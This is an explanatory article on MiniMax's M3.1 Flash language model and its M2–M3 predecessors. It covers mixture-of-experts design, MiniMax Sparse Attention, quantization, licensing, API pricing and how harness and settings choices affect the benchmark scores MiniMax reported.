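# MiniMax M3.1 Flash: architecture, benchmark results and pricing

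## What the model is and the terms needed to describe it

MiniMax M3.1 Flash is a large language model from MiniMax, an artificial intelligence company in Shanghai. MiniMax began selling access to it on 19 October 2026 through its API, which lets customers' programs send requests to the model. On 23 October the company released the model's weights, or parameters (the numbers it learned in training), for anyone to download. The model has about 428 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word), according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026). It accepts text, images and video, up to one million tokens at once. Input costs $0.15 per million tokens and output costs $0.60 per million.

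MiniMax was founded in December 2021 and released its first text model the following April, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax's Stock Doubles in Value*. It then expanded into video and music. It listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 9 January 2026, raising about HK$5.54 billion. MiniMax reported 212 million users and more than 70% of revenue from overseas, according to TechNode's *MiniMax lists in Hong Kong as largest IPO* (2026). Several makers use "Flash" for a model they have tuned for speed and low price, usually offered beside a stronger one. M3.1 Flash is no longer MiniMax's newest model, as the company launched a much larger one, M4, on 3 December 2026, according to 刘 (2026), *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*.

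### Tokens, attention and the KV cache

MiniMax estimates that 1,000 tokens hold about 750 English words. M3.1 Flash has a context window of one million tokens, which is the most it can take into account at once. That is about 750,000 words, more than *War and Peace* contains.

Like nearly all current language models, M3.1 Flash is a transformer. The software cuts the text into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

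The draw is partly random. *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed versions of open models, gives MiniMax's recommended settings. These include a "temperature" of 1.0, which leaves the probabilities as the model computed them, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, which matters for benchmark scores.

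Attention works with three vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To process the current token, the model multiplies its query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far, which gives one relevance score per token. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the values *v*:

weight of token *i* = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output = Σᵢ (weight of token *i*) × *v*ᵢ

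*d* is the number of entries in each key vector. When the model reaches a variable's name on line 900 of a program, for example, much of the weight may fall on line 12, where the programmer defined the variable. Each layer runs this calculation several times in parallel, in units called heads.

Full attention compares the first token with one key (its own), the second with two, and the *n*th with *n*. A text of *n* tokens therefore needs *n*(*n*+1)/2 comparisons in each head of each layer, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a million. A text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons, so the computation needed for attention grows roughly with the square of the context length.

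*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Alibaba, lists this growth as one of the two principal limits of full attention. The other is memory. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them instead of computing them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows in proportion to the context. For M3.1 Flash it takes 34,560 bytes per token, according to vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running models. A single conversation that fills the million-token window therefore needs about 35 GB, and every other request the machine is handling needs a separate cache.

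MiniMax reduces both the comparisons and the cache reads with a form of sparse attention, in which each token reads only a few selected blocks of the context. Tan and colleagues caution that a larger set of candidate tokens can increase interference and weaken recall of distant passages, so a model with a one-million-token window may not use all of that context well.

### Mixture of experts

The feed-forward networks hold most of the parameters of a large model. In a dense model, every token passes through all of them. A mixture of experts replaces each large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called "experts", and adds a router, which scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines those experts' outputs. M3.1 Flash also has shared experts, which process every token. The word "expert" is a little misleading, because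 nobody assigns the networks subjects such as law or chemistry. They specialise during training, and the router selects experts separately for every token in every mixture-of-experts layer.

In M3.1 Flash, 23 of 428 billion parameters are active for any one token, or about 5%. What this saves is computation. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. That makes about 46 billion operations for M3.1 Flash, against some 856 billion for a dense model of the same total size. (The comparisons in attention come on top, and depend on the length of the context.)

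Using only some of the experts for each token does not save memory, because the next token may go to entirely different experts and all 428 billion parameters have to be quickly accessible. Unsloth therefore tells users to plan for the full set of weights in memory, even though only 23 billion parameters are active. M3.1 Flash needs roughly as much computation as a 23-billion-parameter model but as much memory as a 428-billion-parameter one. This is manageable for a cloud provider, which spreads one copy of the weights over many customers. Someone who runs the model alone on a single machine pays for all that memory, most of which is idle at any given moment.

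### Prefill, decode and quantization

A model runs in two phases that place different demands on the hardware. In prefill, the model reads the input. All the input tokens are known from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, and its arithmetic speed determines how long prefill takes. The user waits for prefill to finish before the first word appears. In decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

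Decode requires little arithmetic per token but a lot of reading from memory. For each new token, the chip has to read the active weights and whatever part of the KV cache attention uses. At 4 to 8 bits per parameter, 23 billion active parameters take up roughly 12 to 23 GB, which the chip must read to produce one token for one user. vLLM therefore describes decode as limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory. Providers reduce the problem by processing many users' requests together, so that one read of a weight serves several of them. The output speed a provider advertises, in tokens per second, measures decode, not how long the model takes to read in a 500,000-token document.

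Quantization means storing or computing numbers with fewer bits, which reduces the amount of data to store and fetch. At 16 bits each, a common precision for training, 428 billion parameters would fill 856 GB. MiniMax released the routed experts (those the router chooses among) in a 4-bit format called NVFP4 and most other weights at 8 bits, so the files take up 250.1 GB.

Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, which is too coarse for a neural network without some adjustment. In NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers therefore shares an 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or shrinks the sixteen values to fit the group. This brings storage to 4.5 bits per number. M3.1 Flash also uses NVFP4 for its KV cache, which according to vLLM takes 61,440 bytes per token in an 8-bit format and 34,560 in NVFP4. The scale factors keep the saving to 44% rather than half.

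W4A4 means that both the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate results the model computes as it processes a token, are stored in 4 bits. If only the weights are 4-bit, the chip must convert them to a higher precision before multiplying. If both are 4-bit, a chip that supports the format can multiply them in low precision, which is faster. According to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026), MiniMax moved the routed experts to W4A4 but not the shared experts.

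Quantization introduces rounding error. To limit its effect, MiniMax used quantization-aware training for M3.1 Flash, which simulates the low-precision numbers during training so that the model adapts to them. Others can quantize the finished model further, but the losses are then more noticeable. Unsloth's 2-bit version takes up 143.9 GB and agrees with the reference model on the most likely next token 91.5% of the time. Many of the disagreements will be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another, but a single wrong token can break a long program.

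### Open weights and open source

A model has open weights when its maker lets others download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines, though the licence may restrict how they use them. Open source, as programmers use the term, means that anyone may use, change and share the work for any purpose, and has the source its makers built it from. For a language model, the closest equivalent to that source is the training code and data. Someone who has only the weights can run the model, study it and train it further, but cannot rebuild it or check what code and data its maker used.

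News reports often confuse open weights with open source. "Open weights" is the accurate term for both M3.1 Flash and the preceding model, M3. A headline in 凤凰网科技 describes M3.1 Flash with the Chinese word for "open-source", but MiniMax announced a release of weights. The download page for Unsloth's compressed version, *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash-GGUF*, gives the licence as "minimax-community", which is MiniMax's own licence and not a standard open-source one such as MIT or Apache 2.0. NVIDIA (2026) also lists the MiniMax Community License for its version of the M3 weights.

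### How an API bills its users

Most customers use a model through a provider's API and pay per token, with separate rates for input and output. An M3.1 Flash output token costs four times as much as an input token, which is consistent with the difference between prefill and decode. Many models, including M3.1 Flash, write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and providers generally bill those tokens as output.

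Cached input is the part of a request that the provider has already processed in an earlier one. If a customer sends a long set of instructions, then sends them again with a new question at the end, the provider can reuse the keys and values it computed the first time and run prefill only on the new part. The provider passes some of the saving on to the customer. MiniMax charges a tenth of the normal input rate for cached tokens, and so does the French company Mistral, according to Mistral's *Prompt caching*.

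The billing example in MiniMax's documentation is a request to M3.1 Flash with 1,200 input tokens, 800 of them cached, and 300 output tokens.

| Item | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 400 | $0.15 | $0.000060 |
| Cached input | 800 | $0.015 | $0.000012 |
| Output | 300 | $0.60 | $0.000180 |
| Total | 1,500 | | $0.000252 |

A dollar buys nearly 4,000 such requests. The caching discount applies only to requests of at least 512 input tokens, and the match must be unbroken from the start of the request, beginning with the standing instructions, then the list of tools, then the user's messages. A developer who puts the current time in the first line of the instructions loses most of the benefit, because the beginning of every request is then different.

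Caching matters most when a model does a task in many steps, because the software normally sends the whole history again at each step. If the first request has 2,000 tokens and each of the next 49 is 2,000 tokens longer than the last, the 50 requests total 2.55 million input tokens, of which only 100,000 are new.

### What an agentic benchmark measures

In an agentic benchmark, testers give a model a task, a working environment and a set of tools, then check the result, whereas in an ordinary benchmark they mark its answer to a question. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns what happened, and the model writes the next command, perhaps for hundreds of steps. MiniMax reports results on several agentic benchmarks. DeepSWE requires a model to find its way around existing code, build features or fix faults, and test its own work. In OSWorld V2, the model must operate a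 computer across several applications, and in AutomationBench-AA it must complete business workflows in sales, finance or personnel software.

Such tests are closer to paid work than a quiz is, and they are more sensitive to small differences between models. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake causes failure, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61%. Real agents can often notice a mistake and recover, so this calculation underestimates their success rates, but it shows how a slight improvement per step can lead to a much higher score.

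An improvement in a benchmark score need not come from the model. The program that connects the model to its environment, usually called a harness or scaffold, determines which tools the model has, how its instructions are worded, what happens when the context fills up and how many steps it gets. Testers also choose how long the model may reason. M3.1 Flash has five settings for this, from "low" to "max", and a customer who picks a low one for speed should not expect a score that the maker obtained at "max". The number of attempts matters too, since the best of four runs will look better than the average of four. Scores also vary by chance because the model draws its tokens partly at random. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, which is enough to change the order of several models with similar scores.

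A maker has an incentive to choose the harness, reasoning setting and number of attempts that favour its own model, and can do so without being dishonest. Its engineers know which instructions the model handles well, and may have trained it in a harness very similar to the one used for the test. The text of MiniMax's launch post gives scores without stating any of these choices. Comparisons between makers' models are more reliable when one outside tester has run them all under the same conditions.

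## From M2 to M3: MiniMax's open models, October 2025 to June 2026

Between October 2025 and June 2026, MiniMax released five open-weight language models. M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7 share one architecture and differ mainly in their later training. M3 is a new, larger design, and M3.1 Flash has as many parameters as M3.

| Model | Launch | Total / active parameters | Context window (tokens) | Input | Licence | Main gain MiniMax reported |
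|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 27 October 2025 | 230 / 10 billion | about 200,000 | Text | MIT | Coding and agentic scores near those of leading models, with few active parameters |
| M2.1 | 23 December 2025 | 230 / 10 billion | about 200,000 | Text | MIT | Programming languages other than Python; mobile apps |
| M2.5 | 12 February 2026 | 230 / 10 billion | about 200,000 | Text | Modified MIT | Higher coding and search scores; faster completion of tasks |
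| M2.7 | 18 March 2026 | 230 / 10 billion | about 200,000 | Text | Non-commercial | Building whole programs; office work |
| M3 | 1 June 2026 | 428 / 23 billion | 1 million | Text, images, video | MiniMax Community License | Long context and image input alongside stronger coding |

M2's date comes from a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, *MiniMax M2 & Agent* (2025). MiniMax sometimes released a model's weights after its launch. According to NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* (2026), M2.7's weights reached Hugging Face, a site where makers publish open models, on 11 April. MiniMax launched M3 with a promise to release the weights within ten days. Published context limits for the M2 models differ slightly. M2.1's configuration file on Hugging Face sets a limit of 196,608 tokens, while SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5 / M2.7*, a page by a firm that benchmarks AI chips, lists 204,800 for M2.7.

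MiniMax's licences became stricter after M2.1. DeepLearning.AI's article *Open-Weights Coding Leader* says M2 came under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. LLM Stats lists the same licence for M2.1, and the European Open Source AI Index's *Minimax-M2.5* lists a modified MIT licence for M2.5. With M2.7, MiniMax began to require prior written authorisation for any commercial use. NVIDIA's page lists a modified MIT licence for that model too, but the licence text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *MiniMax Non-Commercial License 2026* explicitly states this requirement. M3's terms are somewhat looser than M2.7's. According to SemiAnalysis, a company with annual revenue below $20 million may use M3 commercially if it notifies MiniMax once and displays "Built with MiniMax M3", while a larger company needs written permission.

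### Why M2 returned to full attention

M2's predecessor, M1, came out in June 2025 and was about twice as large. It had 456 billion parameters, 45.9 billion of them active, according to systems-analysis.ru. M1's attention also took less compute, because it interleaved layers of full attention with layers of Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention.

In its simplest form, linear attention leaves out the exponential in the attention formula. The output for a query *q* is then a plain sum, and the multiplications can happen in a different order:

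Σᵢ (*q*·*k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ = *q* *S*, where *S* = Σᵢ *k*ᵢᵀ*v*ᵢ

*S* is a square table of numbers. The model adds each new token's key and value to the table and can then discard them, so the memory and work per token stay the same however long the text is. But because the table's size is fixed, a detail from 100,000 tokens ago may be hard to separate from the rest.

For M2, MiniMax went back to full attention in every layer. Its pre-training lead, Haohai Sun, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, which MiniMax published three days after the launch. While developing Text-01, the model on which M1 was built, MiniMax had compared its hybrid attention with full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, and the hybrid looked just as good. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which the model has to find one fact to know which other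 fact to look for. MiniMax then devised a substitute test to measure this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But Sun did not know whether the test would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses the benchmarks had missed.

Linear attention also had practical problems. It was more sensitive to rounding error, which made it harder to store its state in few bits, and it lacked mature support for cached input, which agents depend on heavily. Sun thought these problems were solvable. In theory, linear attention takes less compute than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, and Sun expected it to become more attractive as contexts grew.

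MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which each token reads only the most recent part of the text. It replaced some of M2's full attention with these windows and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's paper, reports that both versions scored 99.0 on one retrieval test with 32,000 tokens of context, but at 128,000 tokens full attention scored 90.0 and the windowed version 72.0. On a translation test that supplies reference material in the context, the windowed version scored 45.0, against 60.0 for full attention. Results on shorter tasks were mixed, and the windowed version did better on some, including a simulation of customer service for a shop (67.5 against 62.3).

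This is good evidence against converting a finished model to sliding windows, but weaker evidence against building a model with them from the start. Sun explains that the attention heads that look up distant passages form early in training and that later training can hardly change them. The windowed versions of M2 therefore used heads that had formed under full attention. Sun recommends studying Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, particularly their performance on long contexts.

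Full attention made M2 need much more computation in long contexts. The model has 62 layers with 48 attention heads each, and its keys and values are 128 numbers long. To produce one new token, attention needs about 1.5 million arithmetic operations for every token already in the context, on top of roughly 20 billion for the model's active parameters. Beyond about 13,000 tokens, attention takes more operations than the rest of the model. With a full context window, it takes about 300 billion, fifteen times as many as the rest.

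### How M2 works

M2 has 229.9 billion parameters and uses 9.8 billion for each token. MiniMax argues in the model card that using so few helps agents, which work in a loop of planning, acting and checking, because each step is faster and cheaper. The company says this lets agents finish the loop sooner and customers run more attempts on the same budget.

Nearly all the parameters are in the experts. Every layer has 256 of them, and the router picks eight per token. It scores each expert separately with a sigmoid function. The more common softmax makes the scores add up to one, so raising one expert's score lowers the others'. M2 also adds a learned correction to each expert's score, which helps spread tokens evenly across the experts.

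To test its preference for many small experts, MiniMax trained two trial models on 500 billion tokens each. Both had 17.8 billion parameters, 2 billion of them active. One had 32 experts per layer and used two at a time. The other had 128 experts, each a quarter of the size, and used eight at a time, which raised the number of possible combinations from 496 to about 1.4 trillion. The model with small experts scored 24.1 against 19.6 on a mathematics test and 32.5 against 29.7 on a programming test. It led by less than one point on the other three tests.

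M2 uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key-value head. Its 48 query heads share eight key-value heads, so the KV cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each query head had its own. The cache still holds 126,976 numbers per token, which comes to about 25 GB for a full context window at 8 bits per number.

To speed up decoding, MiniMax added three small modules that predict the next few tokens. The main model checks these predictions in a single pass and keeps those it accepts. This technique, called speculative decoding, doesn't change the quality of the output. In MiniMax's trial, training a model to predict several tokens ahead also slightly improved most of its scores.

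In *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, Raschka describes several of these choices as fairly conventional and finds their combination, including the training that followed, more revealing. MiniMax pre-trained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens and then trained it to work as an agent. For programming tasks, MiniMax collected code changes that developers had accepted on GitHub and had an agent build a working copy of the software around each one. M2 then had to fix the original fault, and a program ran the project's tests to check that the fix made the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Because the checking was automatic, MiniMax could use these tasks at scale for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Part of the reward depended on how fast the model finished, which encouraged it to run tools in parallel.

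M2 also reasons between actions and keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history. If a developer's software removes that reasoning to save tokens, the model has to work out its plan again at each step, and MiniMax warns that performance suffers.

### M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7

The next three releases kept M2's layers and experts, so their improvements came from training. For M2.1, MiniMax (2025) focused on languages such as Rust, Java and C++, and on Android and iOS apps. It reported an average score of 88.6 on VIBE, its own benchmark, in which an AI agent uses the finished app and judges whether it works and looks good. General ability changed less. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, M2.1 scored five points higher than M2 on a scientific programming test and two points lower on an instruction-following test.

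MiniMax reports that M2.5 cut the average time per task on SWE-Bench Verified, where a model repairs real faults in published software, from 31.3 minutes to 22.8. That is a 37% increase in speed, as the company says, or a 27% reduction in time. Tokens per task fell by only 5%, from 3.72 million to 3.52 million, so most of the time saving came from elsewhere, such as running several tools at once. A task that uses 3.5 million tokens would fill M2.5's context window about eighteen times, mostly with earlier history being sent again.

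MiniMax presented M2.7 as its first model to take a large part in its own development. In one experiment, M2.7 spent more than 100 rounds improving a harness, the software around a model, for programming tasks. In each round it studied failures, changed the harness, ran the tests and decided whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. The useful changes included better sampling settings, more specific instructions and a check for endless loops. None of them altered a model's weights. MiniMax also estimates that M2.7 handles 30% to 50% of the daily workflow of its reinforcement learning team, with researchers making the main decisions.

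M2.7 made its largest gains on long tasks. Its score for writing a whole code repository from a description rose from 26.6 to 39.8, and its score for financial modelling in Excel rose from 33.8 to 57.0. MiniMax wrote both tests. M2.7 scored 81.8 on MMLU-Pro, a public test of broad knowledge, down from 85.2 for M2.5.

### What M3 changed

M3 has nearly twice as many parameters as M2, more than twice as many active parameters and five times the context window. MiniMax could offer the longer window because M3 uses full attention in only the first three layers. The other 57 use MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), which MiniMax says cuts the computation per token to a twentieth of the previous generation's at a context of a million tokens. M3's attention is still closer to M2's than to M1's, because it keeps every token's key and value, although it reads fewer of them.

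M3 also uses a smaller KV cache. It has 64 query heads but only four key-value heads, so each token adds 61,440 numbers to the cache, less than half as many as in M2. At 8 bits per number, a full million-token window takes about 64 GB, while M2's layout would take about 133 GB.

M3 was also the first of these models to accept images and video. A separate network, the vision encoder, cuts an image into patches 14 pixels wide and merges them in groups of four, so each token covers 28 by 28 pixels. An image of 1,008 by 1,008 pixels becomes 1,296 tokens, which the main model processes along with the text. For video, the encoder also merges successive frames in pairs.

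MiniMax trained M3 on a mix of text, images and video from the first step, whereas many makers train a text model first and attach a vision encoder later. MiniMax argues that early mixing connects the meanings of text, images and video more closely, and it found documents that alternate text and pictures especially useful. Its launch post doesn't compare M3 with a model that had vision added later, so the size of the benefit is unclear. MiniMax also wrote that its new data pipeline could supply around 100 trillion tokens, more than three times what M2 was trained on, but did not state how many it used for M3.

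Customers can switch M3's reasoning off when they want a quick reply. The MiniMax model card also lists an adaptive mode, in which the model determines when to reason. The price per token is the same in every mode.

### How many experts M3 has

According to its configuration file on Hugging Face, M3 has 128 routed experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses four of them per token, plus one shared expert. Some secondary descriptions give 256 experts per layer, which is the figure for M2. The first three of M3's 60 layers are dense.

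The parameter count confirms this. Each expert has three 6,144 by 3,072 matrices, or about 56.6 million parameters. With 128 experts in each of 57 layers, the routed experts have 413 billion. The other parts bring the total to about 427 billion, which agrees with the 427.04 billion that SemiAnalysis cites from the released files. With 256 experts of this size, M3 would have about 840 billion parameters. The active count also fits. Five experts in each of 57 layers have 16.1 billion parameters, and attention and the dense layers add about 7 billion, for a total of 23 billion.

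M2 and M3 both send each token to one in 32 of their routed experts, but M3 has half as many of these experts, each four times as large. MiniMax's own trial had favoured small experts, and the company does not discuss the change in the launch post. Part of the reason may be that a GPU usually handles a few large matrix multiplications more efficiently than many small ones.

### The scores MiniMax reported for M3

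MiniMax reported these figures at each launch or in its later paper, and they are out of date as of December 2026. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder benchmark related to SWE-Bench Verified, Terminal-Bench consists of tasks done on a computer's command line, and BrowseComp tests the ability to find facts that are hard to find on the web.

| Benchmark | M2 | M2.5 | M2.7 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 69.4 | 80.2 | – | 80.5 |
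| SWE-Bench Pro | – | 55.4 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 46.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 66.0 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 76.3 | 77.8 | 83.5 |

The scores rise in every row, but the test conditions also changed. On SWE-Bench Verified, MiniMax ran M2 in a harness built on the open-source OpenHands and limited it to 100 steps. For M2.5 and M3 it used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. M2.5 scored 80.2 in Claude Code and 76.1 in another tool, OpenCode, so the harness alone can change a score by several points. The Terminal-Bench row spans three versions of the benchmark, including 2.0 for M2.5 and M2.7 and 2.1 for M3.

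BrowseComp scores rose the most, partly because of how MiniMax ran the test. Once M2.5 or M2.7 had used 30% of its context window, the harness deleted the history and let the model continue searching. MiniMax describes no such step for M2. With M3, the harness deleted the history after the model had used 64,000 tokens, so the million-token window contributed little to M3's score of 83.5.

M3's lead over its predecessors in ordinary coding was small for a model with more than twice the active parameters. It scored 2.8 points higher than M2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro and 0.3 points higher than M2.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. According to MiniMax, M3 still beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Pro, and came close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

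MiniMax has published two different scores for operating a desktop computer. The notes to its launch post give 70.06% on OSWorld-Verified, with up to 200 steps per task. SemiAnalysis lists 75.2, taken from a table MiniMax published with the weights. The lower score is safer to use because MiniMax described how it got that result.

MiniMax also gave M3 some very long tasks. In one, M3 had to speed up matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA chip, starting from a skeleton program that did not run. It worked for about 24 hours, called tools 1,959 times and submitted 147 versions. Its first version reached 7.6% of the chip's peak speed, and its best, the 145th, reached 71.3%. MiniMax reports that most other models stopped making progress within 30 submissions. Because this is a single task chosen by MiniMax, it shows that M3 could keep working for a day but not how often it would succeed.

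### What M3.1 Flash inherited

M3.1 Flash has the same total and active parameter counts, context window and input types as M3. The attention layout also appears to be the same, because M3's 60 layers and four key-value heads give exactly the 61,440 bytes per token that vLLM lists for M3.1 Flash's cache at 8 bits.

M3.1 Flash does more than twice as much parameter arithmetic per token as the M2 models, but its attention requires far less computation on long inputs. M2 models cannot process screenshots or take in a million tokens at once. The file sizes are similar: M2.5 and M2.7, with most of their weights at 8 bits, each take up about 230 GB, while M3.1 Flash, with most of its weights at 4 bits, takes up 250.1 GB.

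## How MiniMax Sparse Attention works

MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA) splits attention into two steps. The Index Branch, or indexer, scans the whole context using little computation and picks a few blocks of it for each token. The Main Branch then runs ordinary attention on those blocks and skips the rest. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* and test it on a model about a quarter the size of M3. Their paper appeared in June, the same month MiniMax launched M3.

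MSA builds on grouped-query attention. In M3, 64 query heads share four key-value heads, forming four groups of 16. For each token, each group selects its own 16 blocks of 128 consecutive tokens, and all heads in the group read the same blocks. M3's configuration file on Hugging Face has the same head counts and block settings as the test model in the paper.

### How the Index Branch picks blocks

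The Index Branch multiplies each token's vector by two small matrices. One produces four index queries, one for each group. The other produces a single index key, which all four groups share. To process token *i*, the Index Branch compares its index query with the index key of every token *j* up to and including *i*:

score of token *j* = (index query of *i*) · (index key of *j*) / √*d*idx

*d*idx is the length of these vectors, which is 128 in M3. A block's score is the highest score of any token in it. The group takes 16 blocks. One is always the local block, which contains token *i*, and the indexer chooses the 15 others with the highest scores.

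Taking the maximum keeps a block from ranking low just because only one of its tokens matters. Suppose one token in block A scores 10 and the other 127 score 0, while every token in block B scores 1. Block A's average is 0.08, so a method that ranked blocks by their average would prefer B, whereas MSA ranks A first. *RBS-Attention* (2026) calls this problem with averages "mean dilution" and describes it as particularly damaging when an answer depends on a short passage in a long prompt.

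The Main Branch then applies the standard attention formula to the tokens in the chosen blocks. With at most 16 blocks of 128 tokens each, that is at most 2,048 tokens. It uses their original keys and values, so its result is exact for those tokens. In a text of up to 2,048 tokens, the 16 blocks cover everything and MSA gives the same result as full attention. In a text of a million tokens, each group attends to about 0.2% of the context.

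Each of the four groups selects 16 blocks. The groups share the local block but can differ in the other 15, so one layer can use up to 61 blocks, or 7,808 tokens of context. Each layer selects its blocks separately, so M3's 57 sparse layers make 228 selections for each token. Lai and colleagues plotted the selections and found that all groups favoured recent tokens and the start of the text but differed in which distant passages they selected.

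### How MiniMax trains the indexer

A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how much the error changes when a parameter changes very slightly. The indexer can't learn which blocks to choose from the model's errors in predicting the next token, because picking the top 16 blocks makes the gradient zero. If the 16th block scores 3.2 and the 17th scores 2.9, raising the lower score by 0.001 changes neither the selection nor the output.

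MSA gives the indexer a separate goal, which is to imitate the Main Branch. For each token and group, the training software averages the attention weights of the 16 heads in the Main Branch. It also turns the index scores into weights that add up to one. It then measures how far apart the two sets are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL loss = Σⱼ *P*ⱼ log(*P*ⱼ / *I*ⱼ)

*P*ⱼ is the Main Branch's average weight on token *j*, and *I*ⱼ is the indexer's. The loss is zero when the two agree. If the Main Branch's weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the indexer's are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.18. Training reduces it mainly by raising the indexer's weight on the first token. The KL loss has a usable gradient because it depends on the scores themselves, not only on which blocks score highest.

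MiniMax also lets the KL loss adjust only the two index matrices, by treating the Main Branch's weights and the indexer's input as fixed. In a trial model with 10 billion parameters, Lai and colleagues let the gradient flow back through the indexer's input. When they gave the KL loss a large weight, training broke down within a few hundred steps. At smaller weights, training was stable, but scores on general benchmarks gradually fell. They think training was simplifying the model's attention to make it easier for the indexer to match.

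An untrained indexer picks blocks almost at random, so the Main Branch would learn from mostly useless text. The Main Branch's attention also changes quickly in the first few hundred steps, which makes it a poor training target for the indexer. Training therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the Main Branch uses full attention and the indexer learns to match its attention over the whole text. The model then switches to sparse attention. In the trial model, the warm-up improved both general scores and retrieval from long texts.

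The warm-up also allowed MiniMax to simplify the design. In an earlier version, the Index Branch contributed its own output to each layer so that next-token errors could train the branch directly. With a warm-up, removing that output made little difference to the scores.

After the warm-up, the KL loss covers only tokens in the selected blocks. If the indexer misses a relevant block, the loss doesn't penalize the omission directly, so the indexer can learn to avoid such misses only indirectly, from the blocks it did select. To check for missed blocks, Lai and colleagues compared the indexer's selections with those the Main Branch's own scores would have produced. They found that the correctly selected blocks held most of the attention weight, so the missed ones tended to matter less.

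### How much computation MSA saves

The paper gives these formulas for the number of arithmetic operations in one layer:

full attention = 2 · *H*q · *d*h · *N*²

MSA = *H*kv · *d*idx · *N*² + 4 · *H*q · *d*h · *N* · *k* · *B*k

*N* is the number of tokens, *H*q the number of query heads, *H*kv the number of key-value heads and *d*h the length of each head's vectors. Each group picks *k* blocks of *B*k tokens. The first term of the MSA formula is for the Index Branch and the second is for the Main Branch.

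With 64 query heads, four key-value heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 16 blocks of 128 tokens, full attention takes 16,384 *N*² operations. MSA takes 512 *N*² + 67,108,864 *N*. Dividing one by the other gives

saving = 32 · *N* / (*N* + 131,072)

| Context (tokens) | Saving | Indexer's share of MSA's operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.9× | 6% |
| 131,072 | 16× | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 28.4× | 89% |

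The paper does not put a number on *d*idx, but the 128 in M3's configuration file reproduces its figure of 28.4×.

MiniMax Sparse Attention reduces attention's computation by at most 32×, however long the text is, because its indexer still compares every token with every earlier one. The indexer's computation grows with the square of the length, as full attention's does, but it is 32 times smaller. The indexer has four heads instead of 64, which reduces computation by a factor of 16, and it computes scores without averaging values, which reduces it by another factor of two.

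M3 as a whole saves less than this because its first three layers use full attention. At a million tokens, those three layers account for about 60% of the model's attention arithmetic, and the model needs about a twelfth of the attention arithmetic that 60 layers of full attention would. M3.1 Flash uses sparse attention in every layer.

Since the indexer accounts for most of the remaining work at long lengths, other researchers are trying to make it faster. Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, estimate that similar sparse layers spend 60–90% of their time on indexing near a million tokens. Their method arranges summaries of the text in a tree. The indexer first compares a query with summaries of large sections and then searches only the promising ones, so the work grows more slowly than the square of the length. Using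 a performance model, they predict that their method would become faster than MSA at around 500,000 tokens, but they have not yet confirmed this by measurement. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a two-stage indexer that first picks up to 1,024 pages of 128 tokens and then picks individual tokens within them. At 1,024K tokens, it ran 4.11 times as fast as a single-stage indexer.

### Why the GPU kernel loops over key-value blocks

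A GPU does arithmetic much faster than it fetches data from memory, so the speed of attention depends on how many operations the chip performs for each byte it loads. The obvious program takes one query at a time, loads the 16 blocks that query needs and computes the output. Each key it loads is used by only the 16 heads of one group, so the chip performs about 16 operations per byte. If the next query needs the same block, the program loads it again.

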